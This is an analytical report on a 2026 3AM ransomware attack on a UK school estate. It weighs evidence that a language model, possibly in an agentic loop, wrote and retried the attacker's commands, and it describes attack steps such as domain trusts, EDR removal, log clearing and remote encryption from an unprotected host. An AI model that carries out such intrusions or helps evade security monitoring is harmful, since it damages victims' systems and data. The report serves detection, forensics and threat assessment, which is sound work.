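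After building the trusts, the attacker ran diagnostic checks and restarted the Windows service that maintains the secure channel between domains, the protected connection through which one domain asks another to confirm a login. Restarting the service makes it set up its connections again. The attacker may have been fixing a trust that did not work at first, or just checking that it worked. Bitdefender considers the joining of the domains the clearest example of a person and a model sharing the work. The three hours this took are weak evidence on their own, since an experienced administrator could do the same job in that time.

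Each domain keeps a record of the new trusts until somebody removes it. An estate that restored its encrypted machines but overlooked the trusts would still have three connected domains, and an intruder who got back into one could try to use the trusts again.

### Encryption and the machine without security software

With the domains connected, the attacker reached 50 machines from what Coker calls an "unmanaged host", a machine without the estate's security software. Without EDR, nothing on a machine blocks an attacker from starting an encryptor or any other tool. The machine also sends no records to the security team, so investigators learn what happened on it mainly from its contact with other machines. Bitdefender could not examine the machine the attacker worked from, and it is unclear whether that was this host or a computer outside the estate.

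The 2025 case shows why such a machine is useful to an attacker. The encryptor ran on the one unprotected server and tried to open the main drives of the other computers over the network. In an attack of this kind, the encryptor never runs on the computers whose files it encrypts, so their security software can detect only another machine reading and rewriting files with an administrator's permission. Sophos's product could recognise that pattern, but a product that looks only for malicious programs on its own machine would have found none.

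3AM had separate settings for local and network encryption from the start; Symantec found them in the 2023 version. The school attacker could therefore have encrypted the other machines over the network from the unmanaged host, as in the 2025 case. Coker's account also fits another method, in which the attacker copied the encryptor from that host to each machine and ran it there.

Before the encryption, the attacker tried to remove EDR tools. This would have made sense for either local or remote encryption, because security software on the target could block a local encryptor and might also detect remote encryption. Coker and Ladner both describe attempts, but neither reports that they succeeded. The attacker then encrypted 37 of the 50 machines. Coker doesn't explain why the other 13 were not encrypted. The security software may have protected them, they may have been switched off, or the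 attacker may have left them out.

Ladner adds that the attackers deleted backups of the system state, which are copies of what Windows needs to run, such as its settings and start-up files. On a domain controller they also include the directory of accounts, so losing them can make a school's domain much harder to rebuild. Programs like Veeam make a different kind of backup, a full copy of a server and its documents. The deletion does not show that the estate lost all its backups, although the attacker had been inside the backup system on the first recorded day.

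The deletion may have been automatic. The version of the encryptor that Symantec analysed in 2023 tried to delete system-state backups as soon as it started. It also tried to switch off Windows' recovery options, clear the main event logs and stop a long list of backup and security services. After encrypting the files, it tried to delete the snapshots from which Windows can restore earlier versions. If the 2026 version still behaved this way, starting it would have triggered the deletion without a further instruction from a person or a language model.

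The clean-up commands in Symantec's analysis act on the machine where the encryptor runs. If the encryptor ran only on the unmanaged host, these commands would not have removed the backups of the other 37 machines. If several machines lost their backups, that would suggest that the encryptor ran on each of them or that the attacker deleted the backups separately. Ladner's article does not give the number of machines that lost their backups, so it does not settle how the encryption took place.

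The same routine could have destroyed part of the evidence, because clearing the event logs on each machine it ran on would remove many local traces of the previous nine days. Records that security software had already sent to a central server would survive, but the unmanaged host had no such software. This is one reason the missing software mattered for the investigation as well as for the attack.

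Choosing a Saturday probably helped the attacker, as it had a week earlier. Fewer people would have been at work to notice new trusts between domains or files that no longer opened, and the estate had less than two days before staff and pupils were due back.

### The number of machines, domains and schools

The accounts agree that 37 machines were encrypted. Coker's article says at one point that the attacker was "decrypting" 37 of the 50, but this is a slip, since its opening says they were encrypted.

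Coker reports that 50 machines were reached from the unmanaged host, while Ladner reports about 47 affected systems across several domains. Both articles appeared on 4 November and draw on Bitdefender's research, so the two figures probably count different things. Ladner's figure may be lower because "affected" covers only machines on which the attacker changed something, while "reached" covers every machine that accepted a connection, but this is a guess. Both figures are compatible with 37 encrypted machines, and that number should remain the measure of the damage.

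Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* that the attackers compromised three networks at a UK school. These appear to be the three domains in Coker's account, which all belonged to one estate, rather than three unrelated victims.

More than one school was evidently involved, since Baciu says that the attacker used the trusts to reach other schools. The three domains do not show how many, because one domain can serve several schools and a single school may keep its office and classroom computers in different domains. Descriptions of the victim also vary. Baciu's title refers to "European Schools", while the text describes the breach of a school estate and, elsewhere, of a school in the UK. Ladner writes of one British school with several domains.

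Some headlines made the attack look much larger than it was. Bitdefender's evidence concerns a single intrusion by one 3AM affiliate, in which 37 computers were encrypted. *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) has a title that is easy to misread, particularly in the United States, where a "school system" usually means all the public schools of a district. The article describes 37 systems, meaning computers, in one school estate. Woollacott's headline refers to "attacks on schools", and the line below it refers to a campaign.

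## Bitdefender's evidence that a language model took part

Bitdefender's main evidence that a language model took part comes from 13 September, when the attacker repeatedly tried to run one task through WMI. Baciu gives the exact delays between four attempts. The first three used PowerShell, Windows's built-in scripting language, and the last used wmic, an older command-line tool for sending requests to WMI.

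| Attempt | Delay since the previous attempt | Time since the first attempt | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell command | – | 0 seconds | – |
| Same command again | 41 seconds | 41 seconds | Nothing |
| Revised command | 49 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds | One call (a single instruction within the command) |
| wmic command | 47 seconds | 2 minutes 17 seconds | Everything |

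The complete rewrite came as quickly as the change to a single call. Baciu argues that a person writing it by hand would have taken noticeably longer.

The same pattern held across nine retries. Each came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whatever the size of the change, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. Before the retries began, the attacker's commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, which Bitdefender takes for the pace of someone reading output and deciding what to do next. It infers that a person chose the tasks and a model dealt with the failures. (Coker writes of the "next nine retries", as if they followed the attempts in the table, but Bitdefender's wording allows the nine to include them.)

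The delay between two attempts includes the time for the command to run and fail, and for someone or something to read the error, decide on a change and write the new command. A person takes longer to write more text, while a model can produce a few hundred characters in a second or two. The lack of any increase in delay when there was more new text is therefore better evidence of a model than the speed itself.

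The strength of the timing evidence depends on how long the rewritten commands were. Someone who types five characters a second, a good office speed, can produce about 235 characters in 47 seconds. That is enough for many one-line commands, though it leaves no time to read the error first. A fifty-line script would take the same person several minutes. Hand typing is therefore unlikely but possible if all nine retries were single lines, and ruled out for any retry that replaced a whole script.

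Bitdefender's method of separating retries from new tasks also matters. If it counted a command as a retry partly because the command came soon after a failure, the short gaps between failures and retries would partly result from that method. The size of each change does not have this problem, because an analyst can measure it from the text of the commands alone.

### Who or what could have produced these delays

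An intruder who typed every command would usually take longer to make a large change to a command than a small one. Repeating a command takes a keystroke or two, but rewriting it for another tool requires remembering how that tool works.

A quick retry doesn't show that an AI agent was at work, because people often run a failed command again at once. Some security specialists would nevertheless judge by speed alone. IT Pro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* quotes Roey Eliyahu, head of the company Salt Security, on the JADEPUFFER attack. He contrasts a human attacker, who waits, reassesses and consults after a failure, with an agent that corrects itself and retries in under a minute. All three delays in the table are under a minute, but the longest of the nine delays is a minute or more.

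The unchanged attempt gives a rough baseline because it required no writing. The attacker spent those 41 seconds on something else, such as waiting for the command to fail and reading the error. If that took equally long before the next two attempts, the attacker had only about eight seconds to change the call and six for the complete rewrite. Nobody can type a full command in six seconds, so the evidence against hand typing would be stronger than Bitdefender's comparison suggests. But the attacker may have waited longer after the first failure in case the target was slow to respond, and one unchanged attempt is too little evidence to settle the point.

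Prepared commands would remove most of the typing. Many intruders work from manuals and notes, and pasting a saved command takes the same few seconds whether it has fifty characters or five thousand, so the delays would not grow with the size of the change. This explanation fits the table quite well. The attacker would have repeated the command, edited one call by hand and then pasted a saved alternative for another tool. Switching from PowerShell to wmic is an obvious fallback, since both can send requests to WMI.

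Saved commands become a less plausible explanation as the number of retries grows because, like a fixed script, they cover only the problems their author foresaw. If the later attempts corrected an account name or a setting that appeared in the previous error, the attacker was responding to output. The text of the nine retries is therefore more informative than their timing.

Someone practised at pasting errors into a chatbot could plausibly complete each round in 40 to 101 seconds. The size of the change would hardly affect the time, because the chatbot does the writing. The unchanged attempt also fits this explanation, since many people retry a command before they ask for help. The longer pauses between tasks fit it too.

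An automatic loop involves no copying and would normally be faster. Clark timed JADEPUFFER's repair of a failed login at 31 seconds, but none of the nine retries in the school estate came sooner than 40 seconds. If a loop was running there, the commands may have been slow to fail, the model may have run on slow hardware, or a person may have approved each command, as the affiliates who used Phantom did. Any of these would have lengthened every delay by an amount that had little to do with the size of the change.

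The delays could also have come from the implant Baciu mentions, a program inside the network that passes on the attacker's commands, and this would weaken the whole argument. Many implants collect new commands at set intervals to avoid constant traffic. If this one did so about every 45 seconds, the commands would have run about 45 seconds apart whether they took five seconds to write or forty. A command that missed one collection would have waited for the next, about 90 seconds after the previous attempt. The published range is compatible with this, and the full list of times would show whether the delays cluster around one interval and its multiples.

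Under any of these explanations, the unchanged attempt did not require a language model, because a person or a very simple script can repeat a command.

The longer gaps are weak evidence that a person chose the tasks. Someone could plausibly spend sixteen minutes reading output and thinking, but a slow network scan could also take that long. The attacker may also have been busy on another machine or with another victim.

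Of these explanations, hand typing fits the delays worst. The delays are much less useful for distinguishing between a chatbot, a loop and an intruder with good notes.

### How far nine retries can move a judgement

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in the following example are invented because the real probabilities are unknown.

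Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model wrote the retries. Suppose also that a retry arrives within about 100 seconds, however much text has changed, 80% of the time when a model writes it and 50% of the time when a person types it. Each independent retry that arrives this quickly then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. One raises the probability to only 29%. Nine multiply the odds by about 69, to roughly 17 to 1 in favour of a model, a probability of 94%.

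That result treats the retries as independent, but they all came from one attacker in one intrusion. A person who was working quickly would have been quick each time, and an implant that collected commands at intervals would have affected every retry in the same way. The calculation should also leave out unchanged attempts, which are equally easy for a person and a language model. The nine retries might then count as no more than two independent ones.

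The choice of rival explanation matters just as much, because a person with prepared commands might produce such a retry 75% of the time, nearly as often as a model.

| Rival explanation (all figures invented) | Ratio for one retry | Combined ratio | Probability of a model, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing, nine independent retries | 1.6 | 69 | 94% |
| Person typing, nine retries worth only two | 1.6 | 2.6 | 39% |
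| Person with prepared commands, nine independent retries | 1.07 | 1.8 | 31% |

The same delays may not help distinguish between a chatbot and an automatic loop. If both would produce such a retry 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even ninety retries would not favour one explanation over the other.

Different invented numbers would change the results, but probably not the order of the rows. Nine retries can make hand typing very improbable but still leave an investigator unsure whether a well-prepared intruder was responsible. To rule that out, Bitdefender needs evidence from the commands' contents.

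### Signs in the text of the commands

The most specific of these signs is a mistake. The attacker had taken passwords from Veeam, a backup program with a web interface that lets other programs control it. When the attacker called this interface, both the port (a numbered channel for network connections) and the login method differed from those in Veeam's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual.

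Language models often produce details that look right but are wrong, and people can do the same when they write from memory or copy from old forum posts. The attacker's port and login method could also be correct for a different version or product, because the manual page that Bitdefender links to comes from Veeam's archive of documentation for older versions, and Veeam has offered more than one web interface.

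Bitdefender could test whether a language model wrote the command by asking several models to write the same call and counting how often the same wrong port and login method appear together. If that combination is common in the models' answers and absent from manuals and forums, the mistake is strong evidence that a model wrote the command. It is very weak evidence if the combination matches another Veeam manual.

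Another sign is the use of confirmation files, presumably small files that a script creates to record that a step has worked. A model or a person who cannot see the target's screen needs some way to check the results. WMI reports whether it has started a program on another machine but does not normally return the program's output. Impacket-style tools, one of which the attacker used, therefore often save the output in a file and then fetch it. An intruder using WMI has good reason to leave such files with or without AI.

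The commands also produced "self-labeled output", which probably means that a script printed a heading or description with each result. Scripts written by language models often do this, but so do many published scripts, because a technician checking several machines at once needs to know which result came from which machine. JADEPUFFER's comments were better evidence because they explained the attacker's choices, which few people would do in code they meant to use once.

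Finally, the attacker left numbered revisions of the same script. Many people number their drafts, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of who wrote the script. But they put the versions in order, so an investigator could compare each version with the last and with the error that came between them. If a new version appeared within a minute or so and corrected exactly the fault in the error message, it would be hard to explain as a command prepared in advance.

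Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* relies on more than the generated look of the scripts in its case. Several had comments that mentioned a "pentest", an authorised test of an organisation's security, and many contained the victim's own machine names, addresses and passwords. Northwave asked why criminals interested in money would produce so many customised scripts when they had already reached their objective by other means. One answer is that the scripts took almost no effort. This is a better argument than style alone, because people can easily imitate a style but rarely do hours of unnecessary work. The argument applies less well to the school attacker's revisions, since anyone whose script has failed has a reason to write another version.

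The four signs in the school case would be more convincing if they were independent. Code from a language model often has several of these features at once, but a single script that the attacker had downloaded might too. The signs also do not show that a model was used during the intrusion, and neither do Northwave's scripts. To show that, an investigator would have to connect the text with the timing, for example by establishing that the numbered revisions were among the nine retries.

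Experiments suggest that commands can reveal a good deal about the model behind them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system called Trace, which examined the commands that AI agents ran on a decoy machine and identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions. The test was fairly easy because it used seven models, each from a different family, and a single practice scenario.

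Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require an agent to write something, such as a record explaining a planned change, before it can continue. They identified the right model among 15 about 90% of the time, using the wording of these texts and any model name the agent gave. The texts still helped identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false name. A school's ordinary servers don't require an intruder to write explanations, so Bitdefender had less evidence to use.

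These methods also assume that the attacker is an AI agent. If the intruder were human, a system that can only choose among models would name the closest match. Bitdefender had to determine whether a model was involved at all. Measuring how reliably anyone can do that would require commands from both human intruders and agents, ideally with some of the humans using chatbots. Without such a comparison, Bitdefender's list of signs rests on its analysts' experience, and nobody knows how often the same signs would lead them to suspect AI where there was none.

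### The argument from the domain trusts

Bitdefender considers the joining of three domains on 19 September the clearest example of the shared work, although the retries in the table date from six days earlier. Baciu writes that mechanical work whose steps must be done in order suits a model because the fix comes from reading an error and trying again, but calls this "interpretation and not a finding".

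That caution is justified. If an attacker has a language model, a suitable task makes them more likely to use it, but the task's suitability is weak evidence that they have one. The same features make the work suitable for a checklist, and administrators were building domain trusts from written instructions long before language models could help them. The diagnostic checks and the restarted service do not change this, because an administrator whose new trust did not work would probably take the same steps.

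The individual attempts would provide better evidence. If the attacker made a series of errors while building the trusts and corrected each within a minute or two, the case that a model took part on 19 September would be about as strong as the case for 13 September. The three-hour total does not show how the attempts were spaced.

Coker's summary subtly changes Bitdefender's argument. It attributes the fix to "a human reading the error", while Bitdefender's text says the model was given the work because it could read errors. Bitdefender's version is the one to follow, since a model that needed a person to read every error would save that person little effort.

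The person's part in this step is also an inference. Connecting the domains so that one account could reach the whole estate was a strategic choice, and Bitdefender attributes such choices to the person. But a model given a list of the three domains and told to reach as many machines as possible might have proposed the same plan. In the Aurora case, researchers could read the operator's instructions to the agent, but the school's logs contain only the resulting commands, which don't show whether the person or a model came up with the plan.

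### Outside views of the evidence

No outside analyst appears to have published an examination of the estate's logs, so Bitdefender's interpretation has been neither independently confirmed nor directly rebutted. The news reports rely on Bitdefender and differ mainly in how confidently they attribute the activity to AI. Coker writes that either a person or an AI model read the output of the commands. Ahmed refers to "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting". Ladner claims that only agents could have worked so fast, but the timings don't support so strong a claim.

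BushidoToken (2026), an independent analyst who tracks ransomware campaigns, gives more general reasons for doubt in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*. The analyst argues that the most successful affiliates have largely avoided AI agents. Most current agent-based attack programs are designed to find and exploit weaknesses from outside a network, but leading affiliates usually buy their access from other criminals and already have methods that work once they are inside. An unpredictable agent could also alert the security teams that monitor large companies 24 hours a day, and commands sent to a commercial model create records that investigators might later obtain.

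BushidoToken does not discuss the school attack, and these reasons apply to it only in part. On this account, agents currently offer little for work inside a network such as joining Windows domains, which makes it somewhat less likely that one was used here. But the fear of detection probably mattered less, because the estate had at least one machine without security software and a backdoor administrator account remained usable for five days. A long series of failed commands was therefore much less risky there than it would have been inside a well-guarded bank.

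3AM also does not clearly belong among the groups that BushidoToken has in mind. BushidoToken's article appeared 19 days after Bitdefender's report, and its list of the only known cases among top affiliates omits 3AM. The omission does not necessarily mean that BushidoToken disagrees with Bitdefender, because the listed cases involve much larger operations. INC, Lynx and The Gentlemen each had more than 1,000 organisations on their leak sites, while 3AM had listed 100. Smaller and newer groups have experimented with AI more openly, including n0n, which spent over $7,000 on paid models.

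Even the listed cases show that an agent can be worth paying for inside a Windows network. An affiliate of INC and Lynx spent about $4,500 on models for an attack program that reportedly also targeted Active Directory. The affiliates behind Phantom, whose servers SOCRadar found exposed, reportedly spent $23,900. Some criminals with similar goals have therefore chosen agents, though agents may be a poor choice for most leading affiliates.

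BushidoToken also thinks that leading affiliates probably use models on their own computers to write scripts or sort stolen documents, which leaves almost no trace. If so, investigators will usually miss the use of AI unless a model fails and retries inside a victim's network, so visible signs are a poor guide to how common AI is in ransomware attacks.

### What is unknown about the model

Without access to the attacker's machine, Baciu cannot identify the model, say where it ran or rule out that a person was copying commands and results between the model and the implant.

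If a person copied text by hand between a chatbot and another window, there was no agentic loop. The attack could still fit Bitdefender's broader category of "AI-operated" attacks, which covers any intrusion in which AI chooses and writes the commands, reads the results and adjusts. The company's claim that a model handled the retries could therefore be right even if the phrase "agentic loop" in its headline is wrong.

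The timing of the commands might still reveal something about the attacker's software. Pasquini and colleagues show that the program around a model, which they call a harness, leaves traces of its own. Some harnesses stop a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and return control to the model. Some run several commands at once. In a test with four harnesses, the researchers identified the right one in 92% of runs, but they had designed their decoys to provoke these differences, for example by leaving a request unanswered to time how long the agent waited. Ordinary logs might contain a similar clue. Two different commands that started within the same second would suggest software, because a person copying text would have to send them one after the other.

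If the attacker used a commercial model, the company that ran it may still have the conversation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the victim and the company each hold part of the evidence. The victim can see the harmful actions and the network traffic, but these do not identify the company, session or account behind them. The company has detailed logs linked to accounts, but it cannot efficiently use a victim's report to find the right session among the many running at once. Bitdefender does not know whose model it was, so it would not know which company to ask. If the model ran on the attacker's own hardware, no company has a record of the conversation.

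The attacker's machine would provide more useful evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an AI agent program, leaves on the computer where it runs. With these files, an investigator can often trace a command back through the agent's reasoning to the user's request. The study sorts actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent began by itself and those that nobody can classify. A similar analysis of the attacker's machine could show whether a person told the model to join the three school domains or the model proposed it.

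Even if investigators use such records to reconstruct everything a model received, they may not be able to settle on a single explanation of what it did, because a model can respond differently to the same input. An attacker who used a chatbot in a web browser might also leave much less on the machine than an agent program does. If nobody recovers the machine, investigators will have to judge from the nine delays and the text of the commands whether the attacker used a chatbot or a loop.

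## The warning about "hybrid AI" ransomware

Based on this case, Bitdefender warned that it expects hybrid attacks to become more common in 2027, although it could not tell whether the attacker used a chatbot or an agentic loop. The significance of the warning depends on what counts as a hybrid attack and on how much an attack on one school estate shows about other criminals' costs and plans.

### Bitdefender's three categories

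Baciu sorts attacks that involve AI into three categories:

- In an **AI-generated** attack, a model writes the malware itself, often in bulk. Bitdefender's example is APT36, an espionage group that many researchers link to Pakistan. In March 2026 the company called the group's output "vibeware".
- In an **AI-assisted** attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. Bitdefender reached this judgement in August 2026 about SilkParasite, a China-linked espionage campaign in Central Asia.
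- In an **AI-operated** attack, AI carries out the intrusion. It chooses and writes the commands, reads the results and adjusts.

Baciu points out that "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" describe how someone made the malware, while "AI-operated" describes who or what is running the attack. An attack can therefore belong to two categories at once, for example if a gang has a model write an encryptor and then lets an agent deploy it.

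The school case was also difficult to classify. There was little malware to examine, because the tools were public or came with Windows, and nothing suggests that AI wrote the 3AM encryptor. The label "AI-operated" fitted only part of the intrusion, since some of the activity looked like a person at a keyboard and some like an agent. In effect, "hybrid" puts the case somewhere between an AI-operated attack and one that a person runs alone.

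That covers a wide range of attacks. In some, like JADEPUFFER, an agent does nearly everything once somebody has set it up. In others, an intruder types nearly everything and asks a chatbot for help twice in nine days. The affiliates who approved each of an agent's commands fall somewhere in between. If all of these count as hybrids, so will almost any intrusion in which a model writes commands, because a person nearly always sets the goal. Such a broad category makes the forecast easier to fulfil and less informative.

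### The economic argument

The article by Coker on the school attack quotes the warning and Bitdefender's reasons for it. They form a short argument:

1. A person set the goals, a model handled the mechanical work, and the attack succeeded.
2. The model's share of the work needed no skill or money that the attackers lacked.
3. The approach therefore makes economic sense for attackers.
4. Hybrid attacks should therefore become more common in 2027.

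Bitdefender writes that the attack "does show" that the approach works. It is less certain that the approach makes economic sense ("we assess") and that more of it will follow ("can expect").

The attack succeeded technically. If Bitdefender is right that a model took part, sharing the work with it did not prevent this success, but the case does not show that the model helped. Showing that would require knowing what the same affiliate could have done alone. The 3AM affiliate of 2025 did less damage, apparently without AI, but the two networks had different defences, so comparing the attacks does not show what a model contributed. An affiliate also earns money only if the victim pays, and the number of encrypted machines does not show whether anyone did.

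The evidence on skill is better. Nothing in the toolkit was new, and 3AM affiliates had managed similar intrusions before. However, this also limits the warning, because if the attackers already had the skill, the model only saved them time. That would let existing affiliates attack more victims. It would be a bigger change if AI let people who could not previously break into a network become affiliates, but Bitdefender's comment doesn't support that claim.

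Bitdefender could not identify the model, so it cannot know how much using it cost. A low cost is plausible, given Sela's figure of about $25 per company for the attacks on online shops, although Phantom's affiliates reportedly spent far more in total.

A cheap tool can still be a bad bargain if it gets the attacker caught. Suppose an agent saves an affiliate *h* hours, each worth *w*, and costs *c* to run. Suppose also that its failed commands alert some victims in time and so lower the probability of payment by *d*. If the affiliate's share of the ransom would be *R*, the agent is worth using when

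*h* × *w* − *c* > *d* × *R*

In an invented example, an agent saves an affiliate ten hours of work at $50 an hour and the model bill is $100, for a net saving of $400. If using the agent also lowers the probability of payment by one percentage point, the affiliate loses an average of 1% of its share, *R*. The agent is therefore worth using only when the share is below $40,000. The average loss is $50 on a share of $5,000, but $5,000 on a share of $500,000, in which case the affiliate would do better to type the commands.

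Ladner notes that retries make such attacks "loud" and easy to detect. This probably mattered little on the school estate, but it would matter at a large company with a security team on duty at night. Bitdefender's economic argument is therefore most convincing for small, poorly monitored victims who would pay modest ransoms. An agent might also make payment more likely by fixing an error that would have made a tired human attacker give up. The school case doesn't provide the figures needed to decide between these possibilities.

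### The forecast for 2027

Other affiliates can copy the approach only if they can get an agent that works. In *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, the security company ZeroFox reported a boom in malicious chatbots and stolen AI logins on criminal forums and Telegram channels in the first half of 2026, but it had not seen anyone selling a ready-made agent for attacks. It also considered the code from autonomous agents unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that failed. Even so, ZeroFox thought agents were "very likely" to reshape the affiliates' part of the business within six to twelve months, a period that reaches into 2027.

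The unreliability of AI agents is a reason to expect hybrid ransomware in particular, because a person who checks an agent's work can catch mistakes like JADEPUFFER's lost key. The tools may also have become easier to get, at least among people who know each other, since Sophos believes that Aurora shared its technology with associates.

Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expects ransomware techniques to change significantly within a year, with AI making attacks more dangerous and more profitable (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). His prediction is bolder than Bitdefender's, which could come true if hybrid attacks became common but earned no more per victim than before. Bitdefender, ZeroFox and TrendAI all sell protection against these attacks and probably all follow the same few published cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence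 than three independent forecasts would be.

Bitdefender's forecast also lacks a baseline. The company had investigated one case of this kind, so two or three in 2027 would fulfil the forecast. But a rise that small could easily be chance. If its analysts examined the same number of intrusions in each year and the real frequency of hybrid attacks had not changed, each case they found would be equally likely to fall in either year. With four cases in total, three or more would fall in 2027 about 31% of the time. If they found one case in 2026, they would need to find at least seven in 2027 for the probability of a rise at least that large to be below 5%.

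Even seven cases might only mean that the analysts had learned what to look for. To distinguish a real increase from better detection, Bitdefender would have to apply the same criteria to intrusions from both years and publish how many it had examined.

### The claim to a first

Bitdefender has described the novelty of the case in two ways. Baciu calls it the first of its kind "we have investigated", while the statement that Coker quotes calls it the first "that we have documented in Europe". Both claims cover only Bitdefender's own work. Baciu's wording rules out an earlier investigation by the company anywhere in the world, but the other wording allows for an earlier case outside Europe, perhaps one that Bitdefender documented from other people's evidence. The words "in Europe" may also have been added only for European readers.

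The school attack was not the first hybrid ransomware attack, and neither wording implies that it was. Aurora's hackers were directing an AI agent inside victims' networks in April 2026, five months earlier. One victim was a Belgian chemical company, so the school attack was not the first in Europe either.

JADEPUFFER also came earlier. Clark's assessment that it was "the first documented case of agentic ransomware" is broader than Bitdefender's claim, because it covers cases that anyone has documented.

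Some press coverage omitted the qualifications in Bitdefender's claim. Woollacott quotes the words "first case of this kind" without the rest of the phrase. Ladner writes that Bitdefender considers the attack the first of its kind in Europe. The Belgian case contradicts Ladner's version but not Bitdefender's own wording.

### How the press described the AI

The reports of 3 and 4 November also differ in how confidently they describe the model's involvement and in how much they say the attackers hit.

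| Account | Date | The part AI played | What the attackers hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baciu | 3 November | Several signs "point to" an agentic loop | One UK school estate; "European Schools" in the title |
| Ahmed | 3 November | Timing suggests "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting" | 37 systems in one estate |
| Woollacott | 4 November | Behaviour indicates an agentic loop; hackers "rely heavily on AI" | "UK schools", in a "campaign" |
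| Coker | 4 November | Speed of the rewrite "indicates" that an AI agent wrote the commands | One estate |
| Ladner | 4 November | The attack proves that AI agents are joining organised ransomware crime | One school with several domains |
| Ofonagoro | 4 November | "AI-assisted" in the headline, "signs of possible AI use" in the summary | One school, three networks |

Baciu compares the speed with that of a person writing by hand, which leaves open the possibility that the attacker used a chatbot or saved commands. Coker writes that the speed "indicates" an AI agent, a small change in wording that greatly changes the claim. Ladner writes that only an agent could have been so fast.

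Bitdefender's published timings are too limited to support Woollacott's phrase "rely heavily". The attackers may have relied on AI throughout, but the timings come from a single day and cover a small part of the attackers' work.

Ahmed and Ofonagoro seem to use "AI-assisted" in its everyday sense, in which it is accurate and fairly cautious. Bitdefender's report uses the phrase to mean that engineers used AI to build their tools, which is not what the company thinks happened here. The phrase is therefore misleading only to people who have read that report.

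Bitdefender is partly responsible for the stronger versions. The full title of Baciu's report calls the attack "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop", without the doubt expressed in the text, and refers to schools in the plural. A journalist who relied on the title would have overstated both the evidence and the size of the attack.

### Official warnings in November and December 2026

Bitdefender published its report on the same day that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, launched its annual review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals or others will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. NCSC assessments use a scale shared by UK intelligence analysts, on which "highly likely"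 means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

The NCSC's forecast is more precise than Bitdefender's, because a single attack would fulfil it, whereas Bitdefender predicts a trend. The school attack does not fulfil the NCSC's forecast, which concerns critical infrastructure such as power and water. In the UK, that does not include schools. The forecast also refers to AI-powered malware, and the school attacker's encryptor was, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary program. On a strict reading, even an identical attack on a water company would not count.

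The agency's general view of AI is closer to Bitdefender's. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An attacker who still decides the goals but uses a model for routine work would fit that description.

However, the review's main concern was software flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can find weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws software companies were finding. The school case provides no evidence on this, because nobody knows how the attacker got in.

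The review counted 1,831 reported cyberattacks between September 2025 and August 2026, according to The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026). The NCSC helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. Most successful intrusions still depended on unpatched flaws, stolen credentials or deceiving people, and AI made those methods more efficient. The total excludes the attack on the school estate, where the first recorded activity came ten days after the counting period ended.

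The NCSC has better sources than any security company. Its assessment of the threat up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, as well as industry, academic and public material. The agency does not sell security products, but it is not neutral, because it wants organisations to spend more on security. Its news release about the review, *Cyber chief*, includes a call for "urgent investment in resilience".

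Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap, downloadable models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

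This is the best outside support for Bitdefender's claim that attackers need little extra money, and the period includes the month of the school attack. It also fits Baciu's remark that an attack with AI "does not have to be novel or creative to work". But the NCSC was describing cyberattacks in general, and its statement does not show how many involved ransomware or how the attackers divided the work between people and models.

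In early December the NCSC widened its message, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most capable AI models changes the risk for all organisations. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). These warnings make it more believable that a ransomware affiliate would use AI in late 2026, but they are not evidence of what this affiliate did in September.

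### Counts of ransomware victims

The number of claimed ransomware victims fell in September 2026, the month from which the NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, although it might be expected to rise if AI lets affiliates attack more victims. The security company NCC Group recorded 2,865 claimed victims worldwide in the third quarter, up 23% from 2,325 in the second, according to THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026). The September figure was 821, down 26% from August. That implies about 1,100 victims in August and somewhat over 900 in July, which makes September's count the lowest of the quarter.

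The fall does not refute the NCSC, because counts like these are a poor record of when attacks happen. Bitdefender (2025), which reported 717 claimed victims for November 2025, said its totals come from public sources and leak sites and that it cannot verify every claim. The delays and gaps in 3AM's listings affect these totals too, so a count for September partly reflects summer attacks and when the gangs chose to publish.

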